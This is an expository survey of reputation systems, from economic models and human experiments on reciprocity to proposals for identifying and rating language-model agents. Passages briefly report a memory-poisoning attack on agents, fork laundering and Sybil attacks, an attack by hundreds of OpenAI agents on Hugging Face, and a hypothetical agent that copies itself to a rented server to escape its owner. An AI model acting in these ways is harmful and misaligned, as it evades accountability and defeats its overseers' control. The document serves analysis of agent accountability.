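The hundredth motorist can foresee this. A mechanic who will do a tune-up whatever the car needs is right half the time, so hiring one loses the motorist 0.5 on average. The motorist therefore stays away, which means that 99 engine replacements are enough to end the business. After 98, the mechanic then has the same reason to do a tune-up regardless, and the argument repeats back to the first customer. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, a sufficiently patient mechanic never gets any work. Without that assumption there may be some work, but the good mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

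The losses in this example arise mainly because customers can walk away, which leaves the mechanic no chance to rebuild a reputation, and because honest work sometimes looks like a cheat's. Ely and colleagues show that letting later motorists see how the repairs turned out doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. Having enough mechanics who are honest regardless of their reputation does help. With these payoffs, motorists will always hire if more than a third of mechanics are honest in this way. Ely and Välimäki also find that the losses can be avoided when customers, like the mechanic, have long-run objectives.

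The effect of a record depends on what customers reward, and they don't always reward accuracy. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that motorists were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm where they had passed than to one where they had failed. This may discourage garages from failing clean cars to sell repairs, but it could equally encourage them to pass dirty ones. In the laboratory, the benefits and harms of reputation have both been modest. Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, varied whether players could see a long-run player's past choices. Reputation seldom did harm, but it helped less than theory suggests, and concern for other people outweighed concern for reputation when the two conflicted.

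### How the incentive can be renewed

The main reply to the fading argument is that real agents keep changing, so others never finish learning about them. Holmstrom shows that if talent drifts a little each year, effort settles at a positive level. In the earlier example, if the variance of each year's drift is a tenth of the variance of luck, the long-run value of a unit of effort is about 0.71 instead of zero. If the drift's variance is only a hundredth of luck's, the value is still 0.46.

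Turnover has a similar effect. Wolitzky describes a model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson in which a competent firm may be replaced at any time, without its customers knowing, by a firm that may be inept. If the cost of effort is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which competent firms always work hard, because customers can never be sure that the firm they trusted last year is still there. Without replacements, hard work cannot last in the simple equilibria where a firm's effort depends only on its current reputation. But if the firm's type is redrawn every round, effort disappears again, because the past record then gives customers no information about the current firm. In this model, too, there is an equilibrium in which no firm works hard.

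Quality may also depend on a firm's past investment. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009), in *Reputation for Quality*, find that the kind of news customers receive then determines which firms invest. If a record mostly reports successes, firms with poor reputations have the strongest incentive to invest, because they gain the most from a reported success. If it mostly reports failures, firms with good reputations have the strongest incentive, and firms with poor ones may stop investing.

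A platform can decide how much of its sellers' history to show, though it can't easily control how quickly they change. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, studies consumers who see only how often a seller took each action in the last few rounds. For a broad class of games, these consumers are sure to do nearly as well as possible only if this window is shorter than some cutoff. Monte (2009), in *Learning under Bounded Memory*, shows that in some games the result of Cripps and colleagues depends on customers having unlimited memory. If the signals are noisy enough, customers with limited memory may never learn anything, in which case the seller's reputation lasts but the record doesn't help customers sort sellers.

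Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, finds, however, that showing motorists only recent periods doesn't solve the mechanic's problem. A long window still ruins the market, and a short one gives motorists too little information to change their decisions. Any length in between that gives them useful information also tempts the mechanic into needless tune-ups.

### Sorting AI agents

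When software assigns the work, a record can improve results even if the agents never learn that it exists. Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, built a system that divides a job into tasks and distributes them among language-model agents. It computes a suitability score for each agent,

λ₁M + λ₂ρM − λ₃L,

where M measures how well the agent's skills match the task, ρ is its reputation between 0 and 1, L is its workload, and the three weights add up to 1. The chance of getting the task is proportional to e raised to this score. After each task, the system updates the agent's reputation from its success, quality and speed.

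The researchers ran 19 agents through 150 tasks, five times for each version of the system. Matching on skill alone gave a success rate of 89.1 percent. Adding reputation raised it to 90.4 percent. That is about two more tasks per run, less than one standard deviation between runs. The full system, which also balances workloads, computes rewards and penalties, and removes agents that behave abnormally, reached 93.3 percent.

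The allocation formula gives agents with better reputations only a small advantage, which limits the effect of selection and helps to explain why reputation added so little. With equal weights and a perfect skill match, an agent with a reputation of 0.8 is only about 11 percent more likely to get a task than an equally busy one with 0.5. Most of the reported scores were between 0.75 and 0.80, where the difference in odds is under 2 percent.

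DART's second experiment shows selection much more clearly. Kumal and colleagues added three malicious agents, scripted to start corrupting 100, 70 and 60 percent of their outputs from round 30. The system permanently excludes any agent whose average fault score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65, and it removed the three in rounds 32, 41 and 50. The success rate was 87.6 percent in rounds 30 to 64 and 99.8 percent afterwards. Since a script can't respond to a penalty, the recovery must have come from exclusion, not better conduct. An attacker that knew the rule might keep its average score just under the threshold, a case the researchers leave for future work.

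Neither experiment can detect a discipline effect. Removing the rewards and penalties from the full system lowered success from 93.3 to 90.1 percent, which Kumal and colleagues take as evidence that incentives contribute to reliability. But they describe no step in which an agent reads its reward or reputation, and the reward appears in neither the formula for assigning tasks nor the one for updating reputations. It is therefore unclear how the reward could have affected the results. The system also sends failed work back with corrective instructions, which can improve an agent's output even if its score has no influence on it. To test for discipline, researchers could give all the agents the same tasks, but show only half of them their scores and explain how those scores affect future work.

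## The case that reputation does not bind software agents

In most of the models so far, the record belongs to someone who persists. The mechanic who has replaced 99 engines is the same mechanic when the next car arrives. Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents lack this continuity, so an agent's record neither predicts what it will do nor gives it a reason to behave well.

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for a working reputation system. Four concern the agent itself, which must keep one identity, behave fairly consistently over time, deal with the same community repeatedly and suffer from a bad reputation. New identities must also be hard to obtain. Others must be able to see what the agent does, everyone involved must remember it, and onlookers must learn from watching others lose their reputations. Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which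 lasts, suffers and is hard to copy. A language-model agent, by contrast, is made of parts that its operator (the person or firm running it) can replace one at a time.

### Four replaceable parts

An agent's decisions come from a *model*, a trained network that its operator can replace. Suppose an agent completes 490 of its first 500 jobs, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds only 80 percent of the time. Fifty jobs after the switch, the agent's lifetime success rate is still 96 percent, and it doesn't fall to 90 percent until 400 jobs after. The operator may not have chosen the change, because suppliers often update their models without notice. Most agent products rely on three model families, so one supplier's update could alter many separately rated agents on the same day.

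An agent's instructions are in its prompt, so an operator could earn good ratings with an instruction to disclose every defect and then delete it. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. A model can also drift from its assigned character during a long conversation without any edits.

An agent's tools determine what it can do. If a bookkeeping agent that could only read accounts gains the ability to make payments, its record of accurate summaries is little evidence that it will handle money safely.

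An agent's memory usually sits outside the model, in files or a database that the operator can edit or wipe. Outsiders can tamper with it too. Hu and colleagues describe an attack that planted false memories in agents using only ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98 percent.

The paper's title, *Dissociative Identity*, refers to a disorder in which one person has several distinct personality states. Courts have never settled which state should answer for a crime or a debt. But courts mostly have to assign blame, whereas someone hiring an agent mainly wants to predict how it will act, and its record can still help with that after some changes. In the Mailath–Samuelson model, a firm's record remains informative when hidden replacements are rare. An agent that does a thousand jobs a day and changes its underlying model twice a year could have an informative record most of the time, as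 long as readers gave more weight to recent jobs.

### Punishing a program

Hu and colleagues also doubt that a penalty could improve an agent's conduct. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while it is in use. If someone writes into an agent's context that it has been to prison, it may produce contrite text and promise to reform, but any effect disappears when the context resets. Removing a bad agent also achieves little if its operator can start an identical one within seconds. Excluding agents worked in the experiment by Kumal and colleagues because the three malicious agents did not come back.

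This argument shows that agents may not learn from punishment, but deterrence depends on anticipating it. In the equilibria of Zhu and colleagues, the threat of punishment alone keeps players helping. An agent with fixed weights could keep helping for the same reason if its prompt contained its score and the consequences of losing it. Experiments are needed to test whether models respond to that information.

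A penalty can also work through the operator, who loses income and rewrites the prompt. Companies, like software agents, have no bodies, yet they act to protect their reputations. Hu and colleagues reply that shareholders, executives and employees bear a company's losses. Many operators also bear their agents' losses.

### The cost of free names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a community in which anyone can drop a name and take a new one for free. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma every round. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Whatever the other player does, defecting scores 1 point more than cooperating in that round. After each round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see the history of every name, but can't tell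 whether a new name belongs to a new player.

If players have permanent names, everyone can cooperate with newcomers and defect only against those who cheated in the previous round. That rule fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can collect 2 points, return as a newcomer and collect 2 more. Over ten rounds, the cheat makes 20 points while an honest player makes 10.

To deter players from cheating and then changing names, the community has to make newcomers worse off than established members. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with veterans, who sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of the players are new each round, veterans must defect against newcomers 58 percent of the time. A newcomer then expects to lose 0.05 points in the first round, while a veteran expects to gain 1.06. A cheat who changes names has a 90 percent chance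 of still playing in the next round and losing this difference of 1.11 points, so the expected loss is 1 point, just enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

The figures below come from Friedman and Resnick's formulas for a very large community with hardly any mistakes. With permanent names, the average payoff would be 1.

| Newcomers each round | How often veterans exploit them | Newcomer's first-round payoff | Veteran's payoff per round | Average payoff |
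|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | −0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 58% | −0.05 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 69% | −0.11 | 1.14 | 0.89 |

Under grim trigger, a community could treat newcomers well, but one mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that when mistakes happen, no equilibrium in a large community can do appreciably better than imposing dues on newcomers. Real communities impose such dues. New eBay sellers may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers trading Magic cards had to mail theirs first.

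Dues work poorly as a deterrent when agents are short-lived. By the same formulas, one round of dues stops deterring cheats once more than about 38 percent of players are new each round. An operator that creates a new agent for every job has no veteran's privileges to lose by cheating.

An entry fee can replace the dues. With 10 percent turnover, a fee worth 1.11 points removes the gain from cheating and returning, so members can trust newcomers from the start. But the same fee matters more to some players than to others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a wealthy player minds a fee only a hundredth as much as a poor one. A fee of about 111 points would be needed to deter the wealthy, but a poor player gains only 10 points from an average lifetime in the community and would stay out.

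Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. An intermediary issues each person at most one such pseudonym per community, and members distrust anyone without one. With a blind signature, a cryptographic method, the intermediary can certify the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing the outside of an envelope with carbon paper inside. These identifiers restore almost full cooperation without fees or real names, but the intermediary must be able to recognise each applicant. Programs are easy to copy, so for software agents it would probably have to recognise the people or firms behind them.

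### Discarded names, multiple names and copies

A whitewasher uses identities one after another, while someone mounting a *Sybil attack* uses many at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fraudster who generated music, streamed it through numerous fake Spotify accounts and collected millions of dollars. Dues are less effective against this, because an operator in an open market can give its accounts a history by having them trade with each other. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no useful reputation formula can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all accounts alike. The proof does not cover formulas that give special weight to a few trusted accounts.

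Copying an agent raises a different problem, even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose an operator runs 100 copies, each of which does 100 jobs, and an attacker hijacks one copy so that all its jobs fail while the others' succeed. If the copies share a record, it shows a 99 percent success rate, and customers of the hijacked copy have almost no warning. Separate records would expose that copy, but every new copy would start without a history. Sharing a record makes more sense when the copies have the same configuration and one operator bears the loss for all of them.

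An outsider may also clone a trusted agent and alter the clone. Hu and colleagues call this "fork laundering", because the clone gains trust by behaving like the original.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests rules for tracking copies of an agent. When a user reopens a saved session, the agent keeps its identifier. If a conversation splits into two branches, each branch gets a new identifier linked to their common ancestor. But a user can avoid the link by pasting the old conversation into a new session.

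### Rate the operator or take a deposit

Since operators usually outlast their agents, a community could attach the record to the operators. Chan and colleagues (2025) propose *identity binding*, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its driver. The link need not be public, and a trusted intermediary could reveal the name only when someone has a legitimate claim.

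Attaching reputation to the operator answers much of the original argument, because the operator remembers past penalties, loses money from new ones and chooses the agent's prompt and tools. If one agent's misconduct costs a firm business across all its products, the firm has a reason to test a new model before installing it. However, customers learn less about any particular agent, and a firm can still escape a bad record by setting up a new company.

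Hu and colleagues accept that penalising operators works for today's services, where someone identifiable is in charge. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the top will take the blame for decisions they could not understand or control.

A deposit makes misconduct expensive even for an operator with no reputation to lose. If the community detects cheating with probability q, a deposit D deters a theft worth G when qD ≥ G. With a 50 percent chance of detection, deterring a $1,000 theft takes a $2,000 deposit. But software can work on a hundred such deals at once, which raises the required deposit to $200,000. Linking the deposit to the total value of open deals would also protect against agents that build a record through thousands of trivial jobs and then cheat on a large one.

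Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation. Customers who want honest treatment may not care about the distinction. More seriously, a deposit doesn't help them predict honest errors. Friedman and Resnick also point out that someone must have the authority to decide when a player forfeits a bond, so they prefer entry fees.

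### Tie the record to a version

A record could instead be tied to one combination of model, prompt, tools and memory. Hu and colleagues recommend *configuration binding*, a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its configuration, as part of their alternative to reputation. Any change to the configuration would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. An operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the configuration was unchanged without revealing the prompt.

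This directly addresses the problem of replaceable parts, but someone must decide which changes count. If an agent adds to its memory after every job, a strict rule would keep its record permanently empty. A looser rule would let operators make small edits that greatly change behaviour. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that where to draw the line is an open problem.

Restarting the record only after a material change is a possible compromise, but it has two drawbacks. Suppose that a tenth of the players leave each round and that each remaining agent has a 10 percent chance of an update that restarts its record. If members can't distinguish these agents from returning cheats, newcomers rise from 10 to 19 percent of the community, and the loss from dues doubles from about 5 to 10 percent of the full-cooperation payoff. Cheats could also whitewash their records by making a material change whenever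 their ratings fell.

Both problems arise from hiding the old record. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends giving a fine-tuned system (one trained further on new data) its own identifier with a link to the original. A ledger could likewise start a new score for each version while keeping earlier versions and the operator's overall record visible. Readers could then see how the current version performs and whether the operator often abandons bad ones.

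### What should an agent's name refer to?

Proposals differ over what an agent's identifier should cover. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to an agent and its user, developers and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* focuses on *instances*, each roughly one chat session with its own history. An instance's identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance, and the system part should change if the underlying model does. The identifier can also link to past incidents and safety certificates.

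Hu and colleagues compare such IDs to the name on a ship whose planks can all be replaced. They argue that aircraft tail numbers are informative because modified aircraft must be certified again, whereas agents can change without notice. This criticism is only partly fair to Chan and colleagues, who want the identifier to change with the model. But their basic scheme relies on the deployer to update the identifier, and a new tool or an altered memory would not necessarily change it. Deployers can also fail to keep records current. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.

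Independent certificates could help, but only if somebody checks the certifiers. Chan and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that websites with a TRUSTe privacy certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. If an agent has only a local identifier, a bad record on one service can't follow it to another.

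The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, discussed these questions throughout autumn 2026. Its OAuth group maintains a standard that lets people authorise an application without giving it their password. Flanagan's commentary *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) reports that the group met in September to examine whether its old assumptions still hold for software that acts with less human involvement.

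Some engineers think existing standards are nearly sufficient. *Assembly Required*, an IDPro article, argues that agents are just "workloads", or running software, and can use the same kinds of identifiers and credentials as other software. The article advocates its authors' own proposal, the Agent Identity Management System, which an IETF working group is now discussing (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*). Two competing proposals for authorising agents are both called AAuth.

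*Workload Authorization Grant*, a November draft by Campbell (2026) and engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, proposes that the platform running an agent vouch for an identifier that is never reassigned. This would prevent one agent from inheriting another's record, but the identifier alone would not show whether the agent's model had changed. The draft is exploratory and has no formal standing at the IETF.

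The gap between a name and what it refers to also came up at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, an opinion piece by Flanagan (2026), describes a session there on the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. Flanagan also warns that if services can link an agent's activities, they may discover that its user has a medical condition or is looking for a new job. This is an argument for keeping the operator's real name out of a public ledger.

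These proposals mostly concern who an agent is and what it may do, not how well it has behaved. An effort called AUDIT comes closer to a behaviour record. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argues that agents acting across many services make accountability difficult. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session in July but held one in November. Its agenda covered only scope, use cases and a possible charter, and excluded presentations of technical solutions.

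Another community banned non-human agents from a mailing list. W3C's *CCG Atlantic* minutes (2026) describe enforcement of the ban, which was meant to ensure that every message came from an identifiable individual.

### Agents with no identifiable owner

Records kept on operators don't help if nobody can find the operator. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, an opinion article in *Fortune*, Lopez (2026) discusses California's lawsuit over an attack by about 700 OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez contrasts this with a hypothetical agent that copies itself to a rented server and keeps its money in a wallet that only it controls.

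Lopez writes that nobody has yet documented such a system, but Hu and colleagues report that agents which control their own wallets and reproduce on a blockchain already exist. These accounts may be compatible, since Lopez imagines an agent that has escaped its owner, whereas people may have deliberately set up the blockchain agents to run alone.

They disagree more fundamentally about the remedy. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, wants a credit system for AI agents, while Hu and colleagues consider reputation least workable where no person can bear the penalty. Yet an agent that must pay for its own server has something to lose. If customers avoid it, it may run out of money and shut down, even if it never understood why. Like the selection in Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, this could remove badly behaved agents without any of them planning ahead. But it would fail if an agent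 could move its money to a copy with a new name, so free names would still be a problem.

Hu and colleagues discuss a legal alternative by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who propose "algorithmic corporations" that AI systems would run and humans would own. Such a corporation could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court, so there would always be assets to seize and an owner to find. Hu and colleagues welcome the idea but think it changes who is liable rather than making the agent itself answer for its reputation.

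## Experiments with people whose past conduct is visible

Experimenters can give each person a single name that lasts for the whole game, which software agents often lack. They can also record every choice correctly and hide the record from some players. They can therefore test separately whether people treat others according to their records and whether people behave better when they have a record themselves.

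### Acting on someone else's record

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) put Swiss students in eight groups of about ten, and each student had six turns as a donor and six as a recipient. Milinski reports in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* that in seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing. Donors who rarely gave anything gave only to people with very high scores. FORRT's replication database entry, *Cooperation Through Image Scoring in Humans*, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Russell and colleagues in 2020, which confirmed the main result.

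People outside the laboratory also favour those who have helped others. In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) created new profiles on a website whose members do each other services for free. The profiles differed only in their history of serving others, and members were more likely to grant requests from profiles with such a history. Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, found both direct and indirect reciprocity among 496 people in four rural Colombian communities.

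Records matter most before people have any experience of each other. *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* describes an experiment in which participants played 20 rounds with the same counterpart. In the first round, only the counterpart's reputation affected how much participants cooperated. Over all 20 rounds, reputation had a small effect (a partial η² of 0.016, on a scale from 0 to 1), while how the counterpart played had a much larger one (0.183). Participants treated a counterpart with no record about as well as one with a good record, so bad players could escape their records if new names were easy to get.

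Clark and colleagues pointed out that, under image scoring, a donor has no selfish reason to treat good and bad recipients differently. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2004), in *Indirect Reciprocity and Strategic Reputation Building in an Experimental Helping Game*, found that people discriminate between the two even when nobody can reward them for it. They had 80 students in Zurich play 80 rounds with random partners. Helping cost the donor 6 points and gave the recipient 15. For either the first 40 rounds or the last 40, each student had a public score showing how often they had helped in their last five turns as a donor.

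In all five sessions, students helped high-scoring recipients more often than low-scoring ones even in the half of the game when their own choices were hidden. When their own score was public, they distinguished less sharply between high and low scorers among recipients with a full five-turn record. That fits the theory, because refusing a low scorer now lowered their own score.

### Whether people excuse a justified refusal

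A norm based on standing would excuse anyone who refuses to help a known cheat. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people follow such a norm. They formed 23 groups of six students and added to each a seventh player, who was secretly told to refuse everybody. Under both standing and image scoring, the others should refuse to help this player, but only people who follow image scoring would then penalise those who refused.

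When a student had refused the seventh player, the others penalised that student almost as often as image scoring predicts and much more often than standing predicts. The students who had refused seem to have expected this, since they made up for it by refusing others less often.

The experimenters told 11 of the groups only what each recipient had done in the past, which is first-order information. The other 12 also received second-order information, which helps a donor judge whether a refusal was justified. The extra information made no obvious difference, but everyone had watched all the earlier rounds, so players who weren't given it could have worked much of it out. The comparison is therefore a weak test of whether a more detailed record would change people's judgements.

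Milinski thinks people use scoring because it still works when the record has gaps. Someone who has helped 15 times more than they have refused still has a positive score if a few acts are missing, whereas a single missing act can make it impossible to tell whether a refusal was justified. Later evidence suggests that people vary. Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) report in *Reputation-based cooperation* that a substantial fraction of their subjects consistently took second-order information into account. But someone designing a ledger can't count on readers to do this. If the ledger shows only that someone refused, many readers will probably hold it against them, whatever the reason.

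### The same people with and without a record

Engelmann and Fischbacher's design also gives the clearest answer to the second question, because each student played half the game with a public score and half without. These are the shares of donors who helped, for recipients who had already made at least five choices:

| | Recipient has a public score | Recipient has no public score |
|---|---|---|
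| Donor has a public score | 74% | 69% |
| Donor has no public score | 37% | 32% |

Having a public score roughly doubled how often people helped. A selection effect can't explain this, since the computer paired players at random and the same people appear in both rows. Four in five students helped clearly more often when they had a public score, and a quarter of all the students helped only when they had one. But donors helped 32 percent of the time even when neither player had a public score, so some of the helping had nothing to do with reputation.

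The most common score among students was four out of five when scores were public and zero when they were hidden. Engelmann and Fischbacher estimated that keeping a public score of four was the most profitable, earning 2.42 points per round, compared with 1.92 for a perfect score and nothing for a score of zero.

A record of conduct in one setting can also influence conduct in another. In a typical *public goods game*, four players each decide whether to put €1 into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone pays, each player gains €1, but a player who keeps the euro while the other three pay gains €1.50. Contributions usually fall quickly over repeated rounds. In 2002, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck had groups of six alternate between this game and the donation game, using the same pseudonyms in both. *Reputation, a universal currency for human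 social interactions* reports that contributions stayed at their high starting level and that players who had not paid into the pot got less help in the next donation round. When the experimenters announced after round 16 that only public goods rounds remained, contributions collapsed.

The same researchers later gave 120 students two pseudonyms each. Students used one in both games and the other only in some of the public goods rounds, so their choices under the second name could not affect how much help they got later. They knew which name they were using and contributed much more under the first. This supports the concern about whitewashing, because the same people contributed less under a name that could not earn them help.

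Reputational incentives can also cost less than direct punishment. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) ran four-round public goods games in which some players could send notes about group members to those members' future partners. This option raised cooperation and earnings. Letting players pay to reduce others' earnings had no overall effect on cooperation and lowered earnings.

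### A sign-up sheet by the mailboxes

Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, studied the second question in housing complexes in California. A utility company wanted residents to let it turn down their air conditioners when a blackout threatened. The researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually beside the mailboxes. Residents had to write their name and unit number on some sheets, but only a code that concealed their identity on others. Among 1,408 residents, 8.8 percent signed up on the sheets with names and 3.0 percent on the anonymous ones.

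The company had previously offered people $25 to join, which raised sign-ups by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. Yoeli and colleagues put the effect of visibility at over seven times that in their main text and over four times in their abstract. The discrepancy matters little because the payment had so little effect.

If people sign up to protect their reputation, visibility should matter more where neighbours meet often and expect to stay:

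| Residents | Anonymous sheet | Sheet with names |
|---|---|---|
| Apartments | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Row houses and individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |

The increases are statistically significant for apartments and owners but not for houses and renters. This pattern fits the reputation explanation, although the sheets also tended to be in more conspicuous places in apartment buildings.

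Another test is less convincing. The researchers sent another 1,005 residents letters that did not describe the programme as a public good, expecting visibility to matter less. Sign-ups were 6.1 percent on anonymous sheets and 8.6 percent on sheets with names, a difference that is not significant. But the gap narrowed because twice as many people signed anonymously as before, while the rate on sheets with names barely changed. Concern for reputation doesn't explain the rise in anonymous sign-ups.

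The experiment shows that people act differently when neighbours can see their choices, but it did not measure whether the neighbours later treated them differently. *Helping in humans and other animals* distinguishes concern for reputation from indirect reciprocity, which also requires that others voluntarily reward people with good reputations.

### How much of a lasting relationship a record replaces

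People can also encourage good conduct by continuing to deal with the same partner. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, compared this with a public record by having 144 students play a 30-round trading game. In each round, a buyer and a seller started with 35 cents each. If the buyer ordered and the seller shipped, both ended up with 50 cents. If the seller kept the money and shipped nothing, the seller ended up with 70 cents and the buyer with none.

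A third of the students met a new partner every time and saw no history. Another third also kept changing partners, but buyers could see all of the seller's earlier shipping decisions. The rest stayed with one partner throughout.

| Market | Buyers who ordered | Completed trades (strangers = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 37% | 1 |
| Strangers with a public record | 56% | 2.8 |
| Lasting partners | 83% | about 5 |

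The public record closed about 40 percent of the gap in orders between strangers and partners, and a little under half of the gap in completed trades. Both estimates are rough because each market had only three sessions and the difference in orders between the two groups of strangers was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

According to standard game theory, the record should have closed the whole gap. A seller who expects buyers to react to cheating has the same reason to ship whether the reaction comes from this buyer or the next one. Bolton and colleagues attribute the shortfall to who benefits from a buyer's trust. In the public-record market, a buyer who bought from a seller with no history ended up with 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents from not buying. The buyer learned something about the seller, but only later buyers could use it. In a lasting partnership, the same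 buyer could use that information, and a first purchase brought 40 cents on average.

After being cheated by one seller, buyers became less willing to trust others. When a seller had shipped its last order, buyers ordered from it about 67 percent of the time if their own last purchase had arrived, but only 58 percent of the time if it had not. Honest sellers therefore lost some sales because others had cheated. Bolton and colleagues suggest that a market could counter this by publishing its overall shipping rate alongside each seller's record.

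Buyers responded to the record, ordering 65 percent of the time from sellers who had shipped their last order and 33 percent of the time from those who had not. If buyers had considered only the last order, cheating would still have been more profitable than honesty. A seller who always shipped would have gained 15 cents per order, or about 10 cents per turn as seller, while one who never shipped would have gained 35 cents per order, or about 12 cents per turn. But buyers also considered earlier failures to ship, which made repeated cheating more costly.

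Trade collapsed in the last two rounds in both the public-record market and the partnerships, when sellers no longer had future sales to protect. Everyone knew when the game would end, so by the backward reasoning that Zhu and colleagues use, trade should never have started. One explanation is that selfish sellers imitated honest ones until near the end, as in Tadelis's example of two sales. Some sellers did ship on their last turn, as honest ones would.

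### When more visibility changes little

In *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, Gallo and Yan (2015) varied what players knew about each other's past actions and about their network of connections. The 364 participants, recruited online, formed links and then decided whether to cooperate with the people they were linked to. Cooperation was almost twice as high when players could see everyone's past actions as when they could see only those of their immediate connections, according to PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks*.

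Showing players the whole network did not affect the overall level of cooperation, but it did change who cooperated with whom. When players could also see everyone's past actions, cooperators formed a separate community and earned more from dealing with each other than members of the less cooperative community did. So the record of past actions raised cooperation, while knowledge of the network mainly helped players sort themselves into these communities.

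In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) had 156 subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Some saw only the results of their own games, while others saw the results of every game in the group. This wider record did not promote cooperation, possibly because players who meet the same partner repeatedly can already punish that partner themselves.

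A record can also fail to change behaviour because nobody acts on it. Yoeli and colleagues describe an American experiment in which linking a public goods game to a set of prisoner's dilemmas led to high contributions. When other researchers repeated the experiment with Romanian students, the link had no such effect, because the players did not penalise those who had contributed little.

*Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* reports an experiment with changing partners in which reputation scores and gossip did not raise cooperation in the long run. The researchers suggest that cooperation may have collapsed before reputations had time to form.

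### Small stakes, short games and accurate records

A seller in the trading game gained 20 cents by cheating and had only 15 turns as seller. Bolton and colleagues cite evidence that the size of the stakes can change how much reputation matters, but they kept the stakes the same in all three markets, so their results don't show whether a record would deter someone from stealing $10,000.

A game lasting about an hour cannot test Holmstrom's prediction that reputation motivates people less as the years pass. The argument of Cripps and colleagues also requires noisy reviews, whereas the trading game recorded every shipping decision automatically and correctly. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment therefore overestimates the benefits of voluntary feedback. Sellers in the game also couldn't discard a bad record by opening a new account.

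Inaccurate records may weaken the threat of punishment and also change whom people choose to interact with. In *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) found that uncertainty about reputations significantly reduced cooperation. Players became more lenient about whom they formed and kept links with, which made it harder for cooperators to cluster together. This effect was significant only when the network changed quickly.

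## Experiments with language-model agents whose past conduct is visible

A language-model agent can respond to a behaviour record only by reading it, so experimenters put past moves, scores or messages into the prompt (the text the model receives before it answers). The model then writes its next move. Even a model with fixed weights might act to avoid a penalty described in its prompt, and several groups of researchers have tested this with games that economists use in experiments with students.

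### Records, lasting partners and contracts

*CoopEval* compares records with other ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. It called the moves "A0" and "A1", so that a model couldn't simply repeat what it had read about a famous game. The models played four games:

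- In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player nothing.
- In the public goods game, three players each have one point, and the program multiplies contributions by 1.5.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust more money to another, who decides at the same moment whether to share the proceeds.
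- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

When the models played a game only once, nearly all of them defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games.

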